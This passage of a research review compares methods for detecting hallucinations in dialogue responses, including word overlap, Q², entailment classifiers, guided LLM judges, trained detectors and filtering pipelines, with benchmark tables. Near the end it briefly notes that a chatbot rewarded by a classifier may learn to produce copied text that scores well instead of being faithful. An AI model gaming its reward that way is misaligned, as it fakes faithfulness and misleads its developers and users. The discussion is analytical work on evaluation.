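| Judge | Hallucinations missed | Supported responses flagged | Share of flags correct at a 10% hallucination rate |
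|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 27% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 70% |

So newer checkers that are equally accurate still disagree with each other, as Godbole and Jia found with older models. Liu and colleagues don't report results by word overlap either, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Sol's many false alarms occur mainly on paraphrases.

### How much carries over to dialogue

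Ding and colleagues' AUROC figures for BEGIN provide some direct evidence about MiniCheck on dialogue. The same calculation used for the entailment classifier gives a lower limit on how often MiniCheck gets the right answer when word overlap gets the wrong one.

| Collection | Pairs that word overlap ranks wrongly | Pairs that MiniCheck ranks wrongly | Minimum share of overlap's errors that MiniCheck gets right |
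|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 15.4% | 11.5% | 25% |
| CMU-DoG | 25.7% | 7.8% | 70% |
| TopicalChat | 33.2% | 12.3% | 63% |

On the two collections with longer passages, MiniCheck clearly does more than count shared words. The limit for Wizard of Wikipedia is too low to support a firm conclusion either way.

Both failures Godbole and Jia found are likely in dialogue too, since a chatbot can copy a passage and change one detail, and good replies often reword their source. The size of the effect could differ. Short replies have less correct text to hide an error, which should make checking easier. Pronouns and small talk should make it harder, and a benchmark made of summaries, answers and encyclopedia sentences has little of either. Tang and colleagues found that rewriting claims so that they make sense on their own slightly lowered MiniCheck's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, but they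 still expected this step to be necessary elsewhere. Many dialogue replies need it.

Repeating Godbole and Jia's comparison on BEGIN would measure both failures in dialogue, though only for older chatbots.

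## Comparison with other ways of measuring faithfulness

Alternatives to an entailment classifier range from counting shared words, which takes almost no computation, to having a large language model reason through every claim, which takes far more than the classifier does. These methods use different information, so they fail on different responses.

| Method | What it compares | Typical blind spots | Cost per response |
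|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The words of the response and the passage | Swapped facts, accurate rewording | Almost none |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical representations of the words | Swapped facts, wrong names or dates that resemble the right ones | One run of a small model on each text |
| Question answering | The answers that the two texts give to the same questions | Errors that no question covers | Several runs of three models |
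| Entailment classifier | The passage and the response, whole or in parts | Small changes to copied text, accurate rewording, small talk | One run of a small model for each pair of texts |
| LLM judge | Everything in its prompt, which can include the dialogue history | Claims that fit its own knowledge but not the passage | One or more runs of a large model |

BERTScore is a common embedding measure. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which also depends on the surrounding words. For each word r in the response R, BERTScore finds the most similar word p in the passage P. The precision version averages these similarities:

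score = (1/|R|) × Σᵣ maxₚ cos(r, p)

Here cos(r, p) is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Response A ("It first welcomed visitors in the early thirties") should do better on this measure than on word overlap, because "thirties" probably has an embedding close to that of "1932". But Response B, with its two dates swapped, probably still scores higher, because each of its words also appears in the passage and the formula doesn't link dates to events.

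### Q² step by step

Honovich and colleagues introduced Q² in 2021 to check knowledge-grounded dialogue. It turns one hard comparison between two texts into several easier ones between short answers:

1. A model picks out spans of the response, such as names and dates, and writes a question that each span answers.
2. A second model answers each question from the response. If its answer doesn't match the span, Q² rejects the question.
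3. The second model answers the remaining questions from the knowledge passage. It can also return "no answer".
4. An entailment classifier compares the two answers, with the passage's answer as the premise and the response's answer as the hypothesis.
5. Q² combines the results for all the questions into one score.

For Response B, "The museum opened in 1998 and closed for repairs in 1932", the steps might go like this:

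| Question | Answer from the response | Answer from the passage | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the museum open? | 1998 | 1932 | Contradiction |
| When did the museum close for repairs? | 1932 | 1998 | Contradiction |
| What closed for repairs? | The museum | The museum | Entailment |

If a match counts as 1 and a contradiction as 0, the average is 0.33, so Response B looks suspicious despite its perfect word overlap. The first two questions test the dates separately from the copied text around them, so the copied text no longer masks the error.

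The third question raises the score without testing anything that went wrong. In a longer text, questions like this can hide an error. *TRUE* describes a news summary about the French politician François Fillon. The summary says his wife was accused of working illegally, but the article says she was accused of being paid for fake work. Q² gave the summary a high score because most of the questions had the same answer in both texts.

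For Response A, Q² might generate the question "When did it first welcome visitors?" If the second model connects welcoming visitors with opening, it can answer "1932", which entails "the early thirties". If it returns "no answer" instead, Q² will wrongly treat the claim as unsupported. Negation could also cause errors. "The museum did not open in 1932" might produce the question "When did the museum not open?", and a model that overlooks "not" could answer "1932" from the passage.

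Q² came with its own test set of 1,088 responses from two chatbots trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Three of the researchers labelled the responses, with one person per response, so there is no measure of their agreement. They judged 57.7% of the responses to be supported. *TRUE* reports an AUROC of 0.809 for Q² on this set, but it tested a much larger reimplementation that uses an 11-billion-parameter T5 model for each of the three roles, so the original may perform differently.

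### Ten methods on the same dialogue responses

*TRUE* converted the labels of all 11 datasets to "consistent" or "inconsistent" and calculated every method's AUROC. It used the lenient rule, under which a source doesn't have to support opinions or small talk.

The three dialogue sets are 836 sentences from the early version of BEGIN, 1,088 responses from the Q² set and 8,689 claims from DialFact. The early BEGIN covers only two chatbots and one collection of conversations, and its labels apply to single sentences.

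| Method | What it does | BEGIN, early version | Q² set | DialFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | Counts shared words | 0.864 | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| BERTScore | Compares word embeddings | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.642 |
| BLEURT | Imitates human ratings of text | 0.864 | 0.724 | 0.731 |
| BARTScore | Uses the probability a language model gives the text | 0.863 | 0.649 | 0.656 |
| FactCC | Classifies text after training on altered summaries | 0.644 | 0.637 | 0.553 |
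| QuestEval | Asks and answers questions | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.773 |
| Q² | Asks and answers questions | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.861 |
| T5 trained on ANLI | Classifies entailment between whole texts | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.777 |
| SummaC | Classifies entailment between sentences | 0.820 | 0.774 | 0.841 |
| CTC | Marks invented words | 0.779 | 0.853 | 0.835 |

No method scores highest on all three sets. BERTScore comes first on BEGIN, where supported sentences copy so much of the passage that even counting shared words beats both entailment methods. The average word overlap with the passage there is 0.55 for supported sentences and 0.21 for the others, compared with 0.37 and 0.26 on the Q² set and 0.39 and 0.25 on DialFact. On those two sets, where overlap differs less between supported and other sentences, BERTScore falls to 0.70 and 0.64. Its embeddings come from a model trained on MNLI, so NLI training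 doesn't help much if the method doesn't use the model's entailment predictions.

Q² has the highest AUROC on DialFact. It also ranks first on the Q² set in *TRUE*'s main comparison, with a statistically significant lead over SummaC. But CTC, which is not in that comparison, scores 0.853 on the Q² set, clearly above Q². The researchers learned of CTC only after *TRUE* was accepted and put its results in an appendix. Three people worked on both Q² and *TRUE*, which is another reason to give more weight to Q²'s result on DialFact than to its result on the Q² set.

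Of the two entailment methods, SummaC beats the T5 classifier, which is about thirty times its size, on both the Q² set and DialFact. Splitting the source can't explain much of this, because the passages in these sets average only 23 to 26 words. A more likely reason is that SummaC's classifier also trained on VitaminC, whose Wikipedia-based claims resemble DialFact's. Steen and colleagues' adapted classifier, which is about the same size as SummaC's, later scored higher than every method in the table on both sets (0.894 and 0.925). The T5 and SummaC scores therefore understate how well an entailment classifier can do on dialogue, and training and scoring can matter more than size.

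*TRUE* also examined errors made by the three best methods (Q², T5 and SummaC). One response said that "philately" is a French word coined by George Herpin. According to the passage, it is the English version of a French word he coined, and all three methods missed the difference. Another response correctly described research on cognitive behavioural therapy and added, "so I'm going to try that for now". T5 and SummaC wrongly flagged it, but Q² did not, perhaps because the questions Q² used concerned only the factual part.

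Of 80 examples that all three methods got wrong, 35 seemed to be mislabelled, compared with 10 of 100 examples chosen at random. These counts cover all the tasks, not just dialogue, but they suggest that the scores slightly understate how well the best detectors perform.

### Combining methods

If two detectors make different mistakes, averaging their scores can correct some of those mistakes. *TRUE* tried this with every combination of its best three methods.

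| Combination | BEGIN, early version | Q² set | DialFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three alone | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.861 |
| T5 and SummaC | 0.821 | 0.769 | 0.845 |
| Q² and T5 | 0.857 | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Q² and SummaC | 0.857 | 0.839 | 0.902 |
| All three | 0.862 | 0.828 | 0.904 |

Combining the two entailment methods, SummaC and T5, is barely better than using the better one alone. Adding Q² to either of them helps on every set, probably because its errors have different causes. For example, an entailment classifier may flag a reply because of its small talk, while Q² may miss an error because no question covers it. Adding T5 to Q² and SummaC barely improves results on dialogue, so a developer could leave out this 11-billion-parameter classifier.

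Across nine of the datasets, averaging the three methods raised AUROC to 0.860, from 0.815 for the best single method. The average was right in 25,761 cases where at least one method was wrong, and in 85.2% of those only one of the three was wrong. But on BEGIN, the average still does slightly worse than counting words.

### Guiding a language model through the decision

*TRUE* predates the use of large language models as judges. Researchers can give such a model a passage and a response and ask only for a yes or no, or they can also tell it how to reach its verdict. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions based on the logic of entailment improve the verdict.

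The model first divides a claim into smaller ones. It then searches the source for a phrase that supports or contradicts each smaller claim, and labels that claim entailed, contradicted or neutral. It accepts the whole claim only if every part is entailed. For "The museum opened in 1932 with a show of Dutch paintings", it should find support for the date but none for the show, and reject the claim. Taking the minimum over separate entailment scores applies the same strict rule, but here one model performs every step in a single answer.

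Eliav and colleagues took 500 examples, half of them supported, from each of three datasets in LLM-AggreFact, none of which contains dialogue responses. The table gives the average accuracy of four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The question-answering prompt lists steps like those of Q² for a model to follow.

| Method | Search-engine answers | Long answers to questions | Summaries of interviews |
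|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 70.9% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| Question-answering prompt | 73.0% | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| CLATTER | 76.1% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| MiniCheck | 60.2% | 55.6% | 66.2% |

CLATTER scores 3.8 points higher on average than the plain prompt, and the question-answering prompt scores 2.0 points higher. o4-mini had the best result on search-engine answers, rising from 73.2% to 80.2%. Four models without special training in reasoning gained about half as much on average, and all four got worse on the interview summaries.

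MiniCheck's figures are surprisingly low. Its developers reported an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten datasets that include these three, so a different version or set-up may have lowered its figures here. The table is therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning models outperform specialised checkers.

A smaller test, with 100 examples per dataset and eight models, added the instructions one at a time. Splitting the claim lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points. Adding the three entailment labels raised accuracy to 0.8 points above the plain prompt, and adding the search for evidence raised it to 2.3 points above. The benefit seems to come from making the model look for evidence, not from splitting the claim. Two of the researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found that DeepSeek-R1 identified the right evidence, or correctly found none, for 97% of the smaller claims with CLATTER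 and 72% without it.

Splitting a claim into smaller statements can also lose information. One passage describes two women named Ann Jansson, one a footballer and the other a racewalker who won a medal. The claim that the footballer won the medal splits into two statements that each seem supported. Eliav and colleagues told the models to check for such mix-ups, but no model reported one in the answers they read. Dialogue could make this problem worse because pronouns are even more ambiguous than shared names.

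### Task-oriented conversations

In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a database to guide the judge. Their method, TeQHallu, has a language model store the source's facts in tables, write queries about the response and compare the results with its own first verdict. For the museum passage, a query for the opening year would return 1932, which conflicts with the 1998 in Response B.

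They tested it on DiaHalu's 210 task-oriented dialogues, such as bookings. These have no separate knowledge passage, so the model builds the database from the dialogue itself. The test therefore measures how well a detector finds errors and inconsistencies within a conversation, not how well it checks a reply against a source. The reported recall figures imply that 75 of the dialogues contain hallucinations, and the last column is calculated from that number.

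| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every dialogue | 35.7% | 100% | 52.6% | 50% |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 38.8% | 62.7% | 48.0% | 54% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 74.2% | 30.7% | 43.4% | 62% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 73.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% | 66% |
| GPT-4, TeQHallu | 53.3% | 64.0% | 58.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain prompt | 36.9% | 97.3% | 53.5% | 52% |
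| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TeQHallu | 58.9% | 57.3% | 58.1% | 68% |

TeQHallu has the highest F1 for both models, but for GPT-4 its balanced accuracy is about the same as that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The database made GPT-4 flag more dialogues, which raised recall and lowered precision. TeQHallu does improve detection for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but from a very low base, since the plain prompt flagged 198 of the 210 dialogues.

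The entailment classifier in SelfCheckGPT does badly here, scoring 54%. Its premises are further outputs sampled from a language model, which it checks for agreement with the original output. The score therefore doesn't show how well the same classifier would do with a knowledge passage as its premise.

### A trained detector against general models

Ivanov and colleagues compared general models with small trained detectors on ToolHACE, where the source is a tool's output. This is closer to checking a response against its passage. The detectors label words or write out the faulty text, so they aren't entailment classifiers, but ModernBERT-base is similar in size to one. The table shows F1 averaged over correct answers, contradictions, unsupported additions and impossible offers.

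| Detector | Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None for this task | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None for this task | 64.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | None for this task | 65.9% |
| ModernBERT-base | PsiloQA, a multilingual hallucination dataset | 28.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | RAGTruth | 58.3% |
| ModernBERT-base | ToolHACE | 94.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 95.4% |

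ModernBERT-base scores almost 30 points higher than GPT-4o after training on ToolHACE, but lower than GPT-4o after training on any other data in the table. The training data matters more here than the choice between a small detector and a large judge. However, the same procedure produced ToolHACE's training and test examples, so some of the 94.6% may come from the detector recognising that procedure. The result also doesn't show how well the detector would do on errors that chatbots make naturally.

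The detectors also had to mark the faulty words. On this measure, ModernBERT-base trained on ToolHACE averaged 65.5% and GPT-4o 65.8%. The near tie suggests that the small detector is much better at recognizing that an answer contains an error than at locating the error. The comparison is imperfect because each detector's score includes only the hallucinated answers whose error type it identified correctly, and in GPT-4o's case these may be the easier ones.

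General models' scores also depend on the prompt. Adding a few worked examples lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average from 64.5% to 55.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 65.0% to 63.8%. None of these dialogue tests includes a model as recent as GPT-6 Sol, so the gap between trained detectors and the best current judges could be smaller than these results suggest.

### A judge trained for customer service

A company can also train a judge on its own conversations. Gao, Shen and colleagues did this at ByteDance for a customer-service chatbot called OlaMind (*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, 2025).

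The researchers improve their judge in rounds. In each round, the judge first classifies a set of responses. Strong general models then check each response it accepts. If they agree with the verdict, the response becomes an easy example of a supported reply. Otherwise, the researchers discard it. People review every response that the judge flags. Confirmed hallucinations enter the training data with a written reason, and false alarms enter it as difficult supported examples. The researchers then train the judge on the new data before the next round.

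This saves human effort and trains the judge on its false alarms. But if the judge and the general models both label a hallucination as supported, no person reviews it, and it enters the training data with that label. Discarding the disagreements also removes many of the most informative cases.

The judge's labels matched human labels on 82.6% of 5,000 responses. Gao and colleagues don't report how many of these were hallucinated, which makes the figure hard to interpret. The judge flagged hallucinations in 16.5% of GPT-5.2's responses on their benchmark. On a test set with that rate, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 83.5% of the time. They also don't report how an entailment classifier performs on the same responses.

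OlaMind's final version had a hallucination rate of 19.7% according to the same judge, but this may be too low because the judge also supplied one of the rewards in OlaMind's training. People who checked live conversations each day found hallucinations in fewer than 10% of them, though customers' questions are probably easier than those in a benchmark built around hallucinations.

### Cost and speed

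Steen and colleagues' small entailment classifier works well with a single run per response, while the guided judges need much more computation. In Vukovic and colleagues' tests, a plain prompt used about 800 to 1,800 input tokens per response, while TeQHallu used about 4,500 to 9,700 across five prompts. These prompts have to run one after another, which makes it hard to check a reply before it reaches the user. Eliav and colleagues say that CLATTER also needs significantly more tokens.

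Cherif compared the cost and accuracy of six methods on 600 answers from four small language models. The questions were factual and multiple-choice, so the resulting ranking doesn't apply to dialogue.

| Method | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model rates its confidence in its own claims | 0.688 |
| Self-consistency | Five sampled answers are compared | 0.638 |
| Entailment classifier | Claims are compared with the evidence in the input | 0.584 |
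| Semantic entropy | Five sampled answers are grouped by meaning | 0.527 |
| LLM judge | Another model checks each claim | 0.510 |
| Retrieval and entailment | Claims are compared with retrieved evidence | 0.454 |

The entailment classifier comes third, and Cherif recommends it as the useful option that takes the least compute because it needs no further runs of the language model. However, Cherif also says that a language model first has to split the answer into claims, which takes some extra compute. The classifier was also at a disadvantage because two of the three question sets have no source passage to serve as a premise. On the third, which is based on Wikipedia, its AUROC was only 0.41.

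The judge's low score is weak evidence about judges in general. Everything ran on one 16-gigabyte graphics card, so the judge was a small model too. Cherif also reversed the scores of the last three methods, which had seemed to rank correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. For retrieval and entailment, the reversal lowered the overall AUROC from 0.546 to 0.454.

Cherif proposes saving money by sending answers with a low predicted risk to the entailment classifier and the rest to the more expensive methods. The reported AUROC of 0.634 for this scheme is the average of the separate methods' AUROCs, weighted by how many answers each would receive. This average doesn't show how well the scheme works, because the true AUROC also depends on which answers go to which method and on whether the methods' scores are comparable.

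### What a reviewer can check

An entailment probability alone gives a reviewer nothing to check. Running the classifier on separate sentences helps, because it shows which part of the response lacks support and which passage sentence came closest to supporting it. Q² provides more, because anyone can read its questions and see, for example, that the passage gives 1932 as the answer and the response gives 1998.

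Guided judges produce the fullest explanations. In the sample that Eliav and colleagues read, the final verdict always followed from the verdicts on the smaller claims. With TeQHallu, a reviewer can run the queries again, but the quality of the answers depends on the quality of the database. Vukovic and colleagues inspected 150 of these databases, built from RAGTruth documents, and found that 22 had lost some of the source's information. The final verdict was wrong in 8 of those 22 cases. Vukovic and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the explanations help people make better decisions.

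### When a small classifier is enough

A small entailment classifier makes most sense when there are a great many responses to check. In *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) used one to train a chatbot. The classifier, based on BERT-Large, scored each response the chatbot generated, and reinforcement learning rewarded high scores. This kind of training needs a score for every sampled response, which would be slow and expensive with a large judge model.

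A chatbot rewarded by a classifier may learn to produce text that the classifier scores highly, such as copied text, instead of learning to be faithful. Xue and colleagues trained their evaluation classifiers on the same labelled datasets as the reward classifier, including BEGIN and DialFact, so an improvement on those metrics could partly reflect shared errors. The human ratings they also collected are a better test.

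Small models can also compete with large ones when the training data matches the task. LettuceDetect, a trained detector with 396 million parameters, has an average F1 of 72.8% on RAGTruth, which contains no dialogue. TeQHallu reached 71.3% there with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer with several thousand labelled responses from the chatbot in question may therefore get better results by training a small model than by writing a complicated prompt. A small model also runs on the developer's own hardware, which matters if the conversations are private, and it doesn't change unless the developer changes it.

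Without such data, the classifier is more useful as a first filter than as the final judge. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 100 are hallucinated. A classifier with a low threshold flags 90 of them, along with 360 of the 900 supported responses. A judge then reads only these 450 responses, catching 90% of the hallucinated ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones.

| Set-up | Responses the judge reads | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
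|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Classifier, then judge | 450 | 81 | 36 | 69% |

The filter more than halves the judge's work and removes most of the false alarms, but nine more hallucinations go undetected. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. If both tend to flag accurate rewordings like Response A, the judge will confirm more of the classifier's false alarms than the table shows. If the classifier passes a copied error like Response B, the judge never checks it.
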